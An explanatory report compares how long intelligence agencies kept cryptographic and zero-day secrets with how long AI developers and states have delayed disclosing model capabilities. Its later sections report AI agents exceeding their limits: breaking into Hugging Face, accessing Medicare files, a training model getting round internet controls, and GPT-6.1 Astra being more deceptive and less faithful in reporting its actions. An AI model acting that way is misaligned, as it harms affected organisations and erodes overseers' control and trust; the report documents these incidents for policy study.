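With the toy primes 5 and 7, *N* is 35. To send the message 2, the sender calculates 2³⁵, divides it by 35 and sends the remainder, 18. The recipient uses the primes to work out two exponents, here 5 and 3. Dividing 18⁵ by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, and so does dividing 18³ by 5. The only number below 35 that fits both results is 2, the original message.

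Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, worked out how two people could agree on a secret number over an open line. Both start from a public number *x*. One chooses a secret number *a* and sends *x*ᵃ, and the other chooses *b* and sends *x*ᵇ, with both keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large public number. Each then raises the number he receives to the power of his own secret number, so both end up with *x*ᵃᵇ. An eavesdropper sees both transmissions but cannot easily work out *a* or *b*.

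Academics in the United States soon published the same ideas.

| Idea | GCHQ paper | Open publication | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared key | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Encryption with a product of primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Agreeing on a key in public | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

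The last figure understates Williamson's lead, since he wrote the idea up long after he had it. GCHQ said nothing until December 1997, 21 years after Diffie and Hellman's papers. Ellis explains that cryptographers get the most value from their work by giving adversaries as little information as possible. They normally disclose the work only when secrecy brings no further benefit, and then for historical accuracy.

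GCHQ seems to have gained almost nothing from its lead. Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, wrote that he had come to doubt the whole theory because he could not prove that his method was secure. He estimated that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to agree on one key. Hannigan (2016), in *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as GCHQ's director, also cites the high cost of processing and admits that the agency was "not instinctively keen" to share with outside academics.

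GCHQ built nothing because computers were too slow, but the academics also had slow computers and still saw what the idea was for. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that GCHQ had the mathematics but missed its significance. Armies distribute keys through a chain of command and rarely need to write securely to strangers, so the agency had less reason to think of online commerce or digital signatures. The journalist Duncan Campbell, in *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, blames the closed community. Williamson wrote that he needed someone who knew more number theory, and an academic could have asked anyone in the world. By 1986 American monitoring equipment around a Soviet nuclear test site was using the method of Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, and a leading designer of such systems had first read about the idea in *Scientific American*.

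### Differential cryptanalysis

An IBM team designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974 for customers such as banks, and the US government adopted it in 1977. DES scrambles 64-bit blocks in sixteen rounds. In each round it mixes message bits with bits of a secret key and uses the result to look up new values in fixed tables.

Differential cryptanalysis is a method of finding the key by encrypting pairs of messages that differ in a chosen pattern of bits. Mixing in the key flips the same bits in both messages, so the key has no effect on the difference between them. The analyst therefore knows how the two inputs to a table differ without knowing the inputs themselves. For one input difference in the first DES table, 8 of the 32 possible pairs produce the same output difference, whereas an even spread would give 2. The analyst can work out the key by following such likely differences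 from round to round over a great many pairs.

Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, reveals that he and his IBM colleagues knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and chose DES's substitution tables to resist it. IBM had published the full algorithm but not the reasons for its design. After discussions with the National Security Agency, it concluded that publishing those reasons would reveal the technique, which worked against many other ciphers, and reduce America's advantage in cryptography.

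Outsiders noticed the omission, and many suspected that IBM was hiding a trapdoor in DES. Coppersmith wrote partly to refute them and is hardly neutral, but the cipher's resistance to differential cryptanalysis supports his account. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir calculated that using the technique against full DES would need some 160 trillion chosen messages. They had studied it since 1988 and published several papers on it from about 1990, so the secret gave its holders a lead of about 16 years, far longer than GCHQ's. Even during that time the secrecy was incomplete, because researchers had worked out several of the design rules from the published tables.

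### Long secrets and short leads

Most of these secrets lasted much longer than the advantage they gave. In the table, the advantage ends when others publish an equivalent or, for Ultra, when the war ends.

| Secret | Start | Advantage ended | Years of advantage | Disclosed | Years secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra | 1940 | 1945 | 5 | 1974 | 34 |
| Colossus | 1944 | 1946 | 2 | 1975 in part, 2000 in detail | 31 to 56 |
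| Encryption without a shared key | 1970 | 1976 | 6 | 1997 | 27 |
| Encryption with a product of primes | 1973 | 1977 | 4 | 1997 | 24 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 | 1994 | 20 |

The dates for Ultra are the most debatable, since after 1945 GCHQ could still use what it had learned about cipher machines. Even so, the length of time an agency keeps something secret is a poor measure of the secrecy's value, because agencies can keep files closed out of habit or to protect other secrets, even when rivals already know the contents.

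Public claims of secret discoveries can also be hard to verify. Admiral Bobby Inman, a director of the National Security Agency, said his agency had found public-key methods in the early 1970s, but nobody had substantiated the claim when Duncan Campbell wrote about it in 1999.

### How Washington decides whether to report a flaw

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker make it do something its makers did not intend. An exploit is code that takes advantage of it. A "zero-day" is a vulnerability the makers do not know about, so they have had zero days to repair it. An intelligence agency that finds one can use it to spy on foreign computers, but the same vulnerability usually exists in computers in its own country.

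American agencies decide whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. The agency that finds a flaw submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency and recommends either disclosing or restricting it. Other agencies with an interest have five working days to agree or object. Disputes they cannot settle go to a review board that includes the intelligence and defence agencies and departments such as Treasury, Commerce and Energy. The board votes if it cannot reach consensus. After a decision to disclose, the agency should tell the vendor within seven working days where possible. The board reviews restricted flaws every year.

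The board assesses the case for disclosure by considering how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether the vendor would issue a fix that users would install. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence, military or police work, whether other means would work as well, and whether disclosure would expose sources. It also considers relations with companies and allies. The official criteria therefore include Green and Long's condition about substitutes and the risk of rediscovery, which lowers persistence in Axelrod and Iliev's model.

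Few counts are public. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the office that oversees US intelligence, states that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in the 2023 fiscal year. Ten of them were cases from earlier years that the board had reconsidered, so annual review does lead to some disclosures. The office did not know how many of the 39 the vendors had fixed. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that only the congressional intelligence committees receive the number of flaws agencies submitted and the number they excluded from review through loopholes, so outsiders cannot calculate what share the government keeps secret.

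### EternalBlue

The best-known flaw that the government kept secret was in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files between computers. The National Security Agency's exploit for it, EternalBlue, let an attacker run code on a remote computer without its user doing anything. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years and had debated whether to report the flaw, but found the intelligence too valuable to give up.

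In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA eventually warned Microsoft about the flaw exploited by one of the tools, EternalBlue, and Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May somebody released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

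WannaCry infected computers whose owners had not installed a patch that had been available for 59 days. A published flaw can therefore remain useful for months or years, whereas GCHQ kept its codebreaking secrets after they had stopped being useful. If the NSA had reported the flaw to Microsoft earlier, it would have lost a source of intelligence, but users would have had years to update.

The agency may also have exposed its tools by using them. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had been using versions of related American tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt them from an attack it had observed. If so, the tools were less stealthy, in Axelrod and Iliev's terms, than the agency believed.

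### How long flaws stay secret

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private research group, covering 2002 to 2016. On average, 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure. A quarter of the flaws lasted less than 1.51 years and another quarter more than 9.5, according to RAND figures reproduced in Infowarrior's *The Life and Times of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Their Exploits*. The Intercept (2017) reported that severe flaws were not disclosed sooner than minor ones, and neither were flaws in widely available programs.

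Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile each year. If that rate is constant, the share rediscovered within the average lifetime is

1 − (1 − 0.057)^6.9 ≈ 0.33

or about a third. This calculation is not RAND's. It suggests that an agency sitting on one flaw will probably have it to itself for years. However, an agency with 50 such flaws should expect to lose about three a year to rediscovery, and has a 95 per cent chance of losing at least one.

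Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that RAND's dataset is small and may be unusual. RAND also measured how often flaws became public, whereas critics of stockpiling worry about foreign agencies that find the same flaw and keep it secret. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, an exploit seller disputes the long average lifespan, saying exploits typically last closer to one year and at most three.

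The rediscovery rate also depends on the period, as Herr and Ablon (2017) acknowledge in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, and on the software. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris counted duplicate reports of more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and phone software, and found that 15 to 20 per cent were rediscovered within a year. Many people look for flaws in that software, whereas a private stockpile may consist of flaws that few others would think to look for.

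### AI that finds flaws

All these figures date from when people did most of the searching for flaws. AI should raise the rediscovery rate, but there is little direct evidence of this yet. In one example, Google reported in July 2025 that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that attackers already knew about and were about to exploit.

Anthropic claimed much larger numbers for Claude Mythos Preview, including "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities". VulnCheck, a security company that tracked the public record, found that the first announcement identified only one flaw by its catalogue number, and that Anthropic's later ledger of disclosures omitted it. Anthropic has since counted 88 published security advisories. Some gap between the claim and the public record is expected while vendors fix the flaws. The counts do not show how many of the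 flaws an agency already held, and no published study appears to have repeated RAND's measurement for the years since AI models became good at finding flaws.

The effect of a higher rate is easier to calculate.

| Rediscovered each year | Half the stockpile gone after | Gone within 6.9 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 11.8 years | 33% |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 79% |
| 50% | 1 year | 99% |

The higher rediscovery rates are assumptions. Whether AI produces them depends on how thoroughly models search and how much their searches overlap. If two searchers each find a random 10 per cent of a program's flaws, about 10 per cent of each searcher's discoveries will also be found by the other. If each finds 60 per cent, the overlap rises to about 60 per cent. Models with similar training may overlap more than that because they tend to notice the same mistakes. An agency has little reason to stockpile flaws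 that others are likely to find soon.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

DES is the nearest precedent for a company under state direction. IBM sold a public product and, after consulting an intelligence agency, withheld what it knew about attacks on such products. An AI developer could similarly release a model with some functions blocked, without disclosing what the model could do if they were unblocked. Outsiders might still discover the undisclosed ability, just as researchers worked out some of IBM's design rules from the published tables.

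Public-key cryptography is a better guide to how long the lead might last. Academics caught up with GCHQ within a few years, without any leak, because they were working on the same problem with much the same mathematics. AI developers also work from shared research and similar hardware, and many more of them are competing.

A frontier AI programme is harder to hide than GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography. Ellis had his idea in bed one night, and Cocks needed only number theory to make it work. Training a frontier model takes large computing sites, which are visible to neighbours and in satellite images. GCHQ also had no customers for its discovery, but AI companies sell their models, and buyers may find abilities that the companies have not mentioned.

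Reporting flaws is also different from disclosing the ability to find them. An agency could send every flaw its model finds through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process and report them all to the vendors without ever telling the public what the model can do.

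## How long AI developers have held back what they knew

The known delays at AI companies have lasted months at most, whereas intelligence agencies kept their codebreaking secrets for decades. The table gives the dates for the best-documented models. D means the developer or its commercial partner stated the date, P means the press reported it, and I means it was inferred from other evidence.

| Model | Training finished or first internal evidence | First public statement | Restricted release | General release |
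|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Not published | February 2019 (D) | Smaller versions, February to August 2019 (D) | November 2019 (D) |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (D) | 14 March 2023 (D) | February 2023, unnamed, inside Microsoft's Bing (D) | 14 March 2023, to paying users (D) |
| o1 | By November 2023 (P) | 12 September 2024 (D) | None | 12 September 2024, as a preview (D) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, start of internal use (D) | 7 April 2026 (D), after a leak on 26 March (P) | 7 April 2026 (D) | None, but a model of the same class on 9 June 2026 (D) |
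| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 or earlier (D) | 7 August 2026 (P) | 3 September 2026 (D) | Within days of 3 September (I) |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By September 2026 (I) | 28 September 2026 (P) | None | Shelved (P) |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Not published | September 2026 (D) | None | None by 24 November 2026 (P) |

### GPT-2, GPT-4 and o1

In February 2019 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-2 could write coherent prose from a short prompt, and that the company would not release the full version for fear of misuse. OpenAI released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The public therefore knew about GPT-2 for nine months before it could use the full model. Some researchers suspected the warning was a bid for publicity. *Anthropic Wrote 244 Pages About Their AI Model* (kuber.studio, 2026)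 treats the episode as the forerunner of Mythos Preview.

OpenAI kept quieter about GPT-4. It finished training the model in August 2022 and announced it seven months later. Microsoft then confirmed that its Bing chatbot, launched in February 2023, had been running on GPT-4, so some of the public had been using the model for about five weeks without knowing it. OpenAI's technical report gave test scores but not the model's size or training data.

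OpenAI trained its o1 model to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards the attempts that succeed. In *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck estimates that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, from November 2023, when news leaked of an internal project called Q*, to o1's release in September 2024. Q* was an early result and probably much weaker than o1, so OpenAI may have had the finished model's abilities for less than ten months before the release. It may have had the underlying idea for longer, since the idea must have existed before it leaked. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew the technique.

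Claude 3.5 Sonnet is even harder to date. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had trained it nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released one version in June 2024 and another in October, so it had held the model for two to nine months before release, depending on which version he meant.

### Whether the lags have shortened

Buck thinks companies now release models fairly soon after training and evaluating them, mainly because competitors are close behind. He writes that OpenAI probably can't hold back a leading model for seven months any more. He guesses that joining a frontier company would be about as useful to him as seeing two and a half months into the future. That figure measures usefulness rather than the disclosure lag, and it covers safety research and training methods as well as capabilities. He is unsure of it, though the median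 answer from staff he asked was similar.

The delay for GPT-4 was within Kokotajlo's range of three to nine months, and o1's was slightly longer than nine months. The delay for Mythos Preview was six weeks, well short of that range, and there was no delay for Astra if we count from the day OpenAI says it reached its conclusion. Based on these four cases, Buck seems right about 2026, and Kokotajlo's range seems to describe 2022 to 2024 well.

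However, the GPT-4 count starts at the end of training, while the Mythos count starts when staff began to use the model, which may be months later. Anthropic has not published when it finished pre-training Mythos. If it finished three months before internal use began, the lag measured the same way as GPT-4's would be more than four months, which is within Kokotajlo's range. Some of the apparent shortening may come from the different starting points.

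Buck also expects the trend to reverse if one company pulls far ahead, for example because its models speed up its own research. That company would then face less pressure to release anything and could keep its best models for internal use.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after staff began using it. Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos* (2026), a vendor's blog, says an accidental leak had already revealed the model on 26 March. If that date is right, Anthropic kept the model secret for 30 days, and it is unclear whether the leak brought the announcement forward. On the day internal use began, Anthropic also published a risk report under a new version of its safety policy, which extends such reports to internal models that the company thinks add significant risk. Readers later asked whether the report should have covered Mythos.

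The announcement disclosed the model's capabilities as well as its existence. *Overview*, hugobowne's notes on the system card, lists the main cyber results. In a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox 147 browser, Mythos Preview succeeded in 84 per cent of attempts, compared with 15.2 per cent for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. In 72.4 per cent of attempts, it gained the ability to run any code it chose. It also solved every task in Cybench, a standard set of hacking exercises. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

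Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing, a scheme for defenders. According to hugobowne, the company's safety policy did not require this restriction. A company that read the same policy less cautiously could have released the model to everyone.

A similar model became generally available nine weeks later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the launch on 9 June of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic said was more capable than any of its earlier releases. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 blocks high-risk work in biology and cyber security, while trusted partners get Mythos 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted. Government action held back both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at points in 2026, so their release dates are a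 poor guide to what the companies would have chosen.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

OpenAI dates its finding that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities to 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported this the same day and said it could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. But OpenAI has not published the date of the first test result that worried its staff. If a company announces a finding on the day it makes it official, the delay between the two is zero, however long the evidence has been building up.

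The public still had 27 days' warning before release, and in that time OpenAI gathered better evidence. Astra's perfect score on a public exploit test might have been partly due to answers in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did far better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test it also found two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it was reporting to V8's maintainers. OpenAI meanwhile strengthened its safeguards, and Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful cyber requests designed to get round them, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.

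OpenAI's account of the model's behaviour was less complete. The company set up decoy targets to see whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Sol tried to reach them in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never did. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that UK AISI, testing in a different simulation, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised software supply-chain attacks. Both results can be true, but anyone who read only OpenAI's post would have had a more favourable picture of Astra.

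OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for reporting what it had done. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor. Mint reports that OpenAI had made the model less inclined to give up on hard tasks, which seems to have made it harder to keep within its limits.

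This time OpenAI disclosed the model's faults and said little about its strengths. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but does not name them. Outsiders therefore know why OpenAI scrapped the launch, but not how much more GPT-6.1 Astra can do than the Astra they have.

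### A model known by its theorems

OpenAI disclosed an unreleased model's mathematical ability mainly by publishing the model's results. In September 2026 it said its AI agents had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In October it published hundreds more mathematical results from the same model. Mathematicians can check the results without using the model, so this kind of disclosure is more convincing than a test score and reveals less than access would. But a list of successes leaves out how many problems the model failed to solve and how much computing power it used.

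OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which the company published on 22 November, that it had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. The "groundbreaking" results began when it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Pachocki doesn't give the date of the switch, so outsiders can't calculate how long before publication it happened.

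Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token (a word or part of a word), researchers take the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. They average these logarithms and reverse the sign, so a lower figure is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, its figures translate into these typical probabilities for the right token:

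| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The mathematics model | 0.76 | 47% |

Developers usually treat log-perplexity figures as trade secrets, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found none available from other companies. Publishing them is an unusually early disclosure, because a developer can measure log-perplexity before anyone knows what the model can do. The disclosure is also limited for that reason, and Pachocki concedes that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them, because most of that progress came from later stages of training.

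### What moved the companies

Competition can both hasten and discourage disclosure. Two mathematicians, one of them Anthropic's Levent Alpöge working in a personal capacity, posted results on fluid equations on the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. At least one side probably knew what the other was about to do. But Charnock and colleagues warn that news of a strong internal model can help competitors or push them to speed up. Pachocki accepts that his figures give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI, but says the need for shared safety measures matters more.

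Leaks partly forced the companies to disclose what they knew in at least two cases, o1 and Mythos Preview. A harmful incident also seems to have changed attitudes. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A source told Axios for *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that the incident had started a broader change in how the laboratories thought about building larger models safely. The Astra warning followed within a month, and OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the model. Investors may also influence disclosure, since calling a product "too dangerous to release" could attract their attention.

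The evidence that investor concerns delay disclosure is suggestive at best. In November Alpöge claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known unsolved problem in mathematics, with Claude's help. Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher* reports that he messaged Amodei on a Sunday night to ask about announcing the result and posted the claim on a Friday. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as writing that "there was a constraint to respect". Companies face legal limits on publicity when they go public, but Alpöge did not explain the constraint, and he rejected a cynical reading of the timing. Early checks by other mathematicians were encouraging, though the institute that offers a prize for the proof still listed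 the problem as unsolved.

### Days and weeks of outside testing

Knowing how long testing takes helps in judging a company's claim that it is silent because testing is under way. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the published figures for outside testers. miclchen used an AI model for the search and checked some of its findings by hand. Some figures count days of access and others count days of work, and many companies publish nothing.

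| Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work, with access from 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access from 7 days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
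| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests allowing at least 20 business days to test for most serious risks. In the table, only METR's access to GPT-5 lasted that long. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

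Outside testing explains little of the longer delays in disclosure. METR first got access to a version of o1 fifteen days before release, about 5 per cent of the ten months that Buck counts. A company's own testing can take much longer, and building safeguards longer still, but outsiders rarely learn how much of the delay either took.

### The Medicare files

The companies have also been slow to report harm. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September, two to four months after the incident.

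For most of that time OpenAI did not know about the intrusion, because its monitoring had missed it. Its deliberate silence towards the government began only in August and could have lasted anything from a day to two months. A later incident shows how much difference monitoring can make. On 20 September a research model that OpenAI was training got round the controls that kept it off the internet and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, and OpenAI told the public on 25 September.

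### Models missing from the record

The table at the start of this section, like the historical cases, leaves out anything still secret. It also covers only two American companies, which publish more than most.

Some models nearly went unrecorded. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model, which the company had not publicly named, played a key part in the attack on Hugging Face and that OpenAI had since deactivated it. Without the attack, outsiders might never have known that the model existed. The Claude model behind the Riemann claim is almost as obscure. Mills describes it as an unreleased "research" version, while International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that Alpöge's announcement did not say which version he had used. The public does not seem to have learned of either model through a system card.

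The sources in Mills's article who favour keeping the strongest models internal are worried about safety, whereas Buck expected a company to do so because it was far ahead. Either motive would lengthen the wait for access but not necessarily the disclosure lag, since OpenAI has shown that it can publish a model's results or log-perplexity without releasing the model. Pachocki's chart already includes one such model, and Mowshowitz describes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and this "next internal model".

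## AI systems that states build or commission for themselves

Governments that own or commission AI models provide more direct evidence than OpenAI and Anthropic do. These governments have announced their public research models early and published a great deal about them. They have disclosed much less about their military and intelligence models, and most public knowledge of these comes from suppliers and journalists.

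### Switzerland's Apertus

Apertus is a family of language models from Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). Meyer and Anchisi (2025) announced it on 9 July 2025 in EPFL's *A language model built for the public good*, while the model was still "in final testing". The institutes released it 55 days later, on 2 September, according to Swisscom (2025), the telecommunications company that supported the project.

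According to *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the institutes published the weights of two models, earlier versions saved during training, the training code, the tests, and the scripts for rebuilding the training data. They disclosed that the models exist, how strong they are, how they were made and who can use them. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed all four for any recent model.

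Apertus's developers had almost no reason to keep the model secret. In the July announcement, the project's leaders said that open models help research on AI's risks, make it easier to comply with regulation, and attract talent. EPFL's release statement, *Apertus*, adds the aim of strengthening Swiss expertise across research and industry. Public money paid for much of the work, including more than 10 million hours of processor time at CSCS. Keeping outsiders from using the model would have defeated the project's purpose.

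The institutes behind Apertus considered holding the model back. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested by hand whether it would help with weapons, medical disinformation or propaganda, and found nothing that would have justified a delay. The team went further with Apertus 1.5, which CSCS (2026) announced on 24 July 2026. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Apertus 1.5* that a single risk that was both likely and serious could block the release. Anyone who has a model's weights can train away its refusals, so the team made versions without refusals, tested them, and gave outside evaluators access to them.

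Xu and colleagues do not publish the criteria for these tests, because publishing them could help someone do harm. They offer the review report on request. Fifteen outside organisations received the weights a month before the release, mainly to check that the models would run properly on their systems. So even a programme committed to full openness let selected outsiders know more than the public for a time, and it still withholds some information about dangerous uses.

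Testing probably found few frontier capabilities in the Swiss Apertus models because there were few to find. Xu and colleagues write that fully open models still trail those whose developers publish only the weights. In one of their tests, prompts that people wrote to get round the safeguards succeeded against the smaller Apertus 1.5 model 31.5 per cent of the time. They conclude that the main protection against misuse is the models' limited ability. Training the larger of the original Apertus models took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ calculations, a fifteenth of the threshold the US government chose in January 2025 to identify the most advanced closed models (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The Swiss team used at most 4,096 processors, while Woodward and Rogoyski put the normal size of a frontier cluster in 2026 at 100,000.

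The team's rule on severe risks suggests that the team would refuse to release a model with the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. The rule leaves unclear whether the team would tell the public why.

### Public models elsewhere

Other governments have also been quick to announce their models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, announced its Falcon model on 15 March 2023 and published the weights in May. Falcon then led a widely used ranking of open models. But when the institute announced Falcon, it claimed that the model beat GPT-3, which was almost three years old, and OpenAI had announced GPT-4 the day before.

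A second model from the United Arab Emirates shows why such announcements need checking. In September 2025 a state university in Abu Dhabi and the technology group G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba, and claimed that it matched much larger systems. Within days, researchers at ETH Zurich replied that some of the test problems had been in the training data and that the comparisons with other models unfairly favoured K2 Think. They could check the claims because the developers had published so much. The Emirates also have a reason to look advanced, because they want foreign partners and chips. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the country has put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 and accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China.

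South Korea announces test results for its national AI models on a schedule. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams to build the models, with a target of 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading ones. It said it would test them about every six months and drop the weakest. In January 2026 it announced the first results and eliminated two teams, including one from Naver, the country's biggest internet company. A fixed timetable makes it harder for officials to withhold a result, whether embarrassing or impressive. However, the 95 per cent target shows that the ministry expected its models to trail the leading ones.

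India supports Sarvam, a company whose models specialise in Indian languages. Woodward and Rogoyski say the country aims to be useful in health and education rather than to match the leaders. Sarvam presented its largest models in February 2026 at a summit that the Indian government hosted in New Delhi, where publicity was plainly part of the purpose.

The closest to an exception is WuDao 2.0, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a laboratory supported by China's science ministry and the city government, announced in June 2021. The model had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, and the academy claimed it matched or beat the best results on nine tests. If that was right, a state-backed laboratory promptly announced a world lead. But WuDao used only some of its parameters for each word, so its size exaggerated its strength, and few outsiders ever used the full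 model. The academy also had no obvious military secret to protect, since WuDao's best-known skills were writing and making pictures.

Except for WuDao, none of these models led the world when its developers announced it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index whose top fifty models all come from the United States and China, and they find no other state on a credible path to independent frontier capability. They add that a trailing state can still produce a respectable model, because better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A programme that reaches that level two years after the leaders therefore needs roughly an eighth of the computing power they used.

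The public models are weak evidence of whether governments would disclose a frontier capability, because a government gives up no military advantage by releasing a chatbot weaker than ones already on sale. Almost any theory would predict openness in that case. The releases do show that governments value the prestige and users that openness brings, but not how they would weigh those benefits against a real lead.

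### The Genesis Mission

The American programme most likely to create that conflict is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order directed the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' computers and scientific data into a shared platform, and to train scientific models and AI agents on it. The department had 270 days, until August 2026, to try to demonstrate a first working version on at least one scientific problem.

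The order covers protecting results in far more detail than publishing them. Outside partners must follow rules on classification and export control, and the department must set policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets. The energy secretary reports on progress to the president every year. The order imposes no general duty to publish the models or to tell the public when one can do something new.

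The department therefore has to choose between its own customs of publication and secrecy. Some of its laboratories do open science and publish in journals, while others design nuclear weapons in secret. It would probably announce a model that discovers better battery materials. If the model turned out to be equally good at designing explosives, the choice would be harder, because both customs would apply to the same discovery.

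### Military and intelligence systems

For systems that armed forces and spies use, existence, capability and use have become public at different times and from different sources.

| System | Existence | Capability | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven | Pentagon, within months of starting it in April 2017 | Pentagon, in general terms | US officer's command, February 2024, on air strikes that month |
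| Isolated GPT-4 service | Microsoft, about five days after it went live in May 2024 | Known from the public model | Not disclosed |
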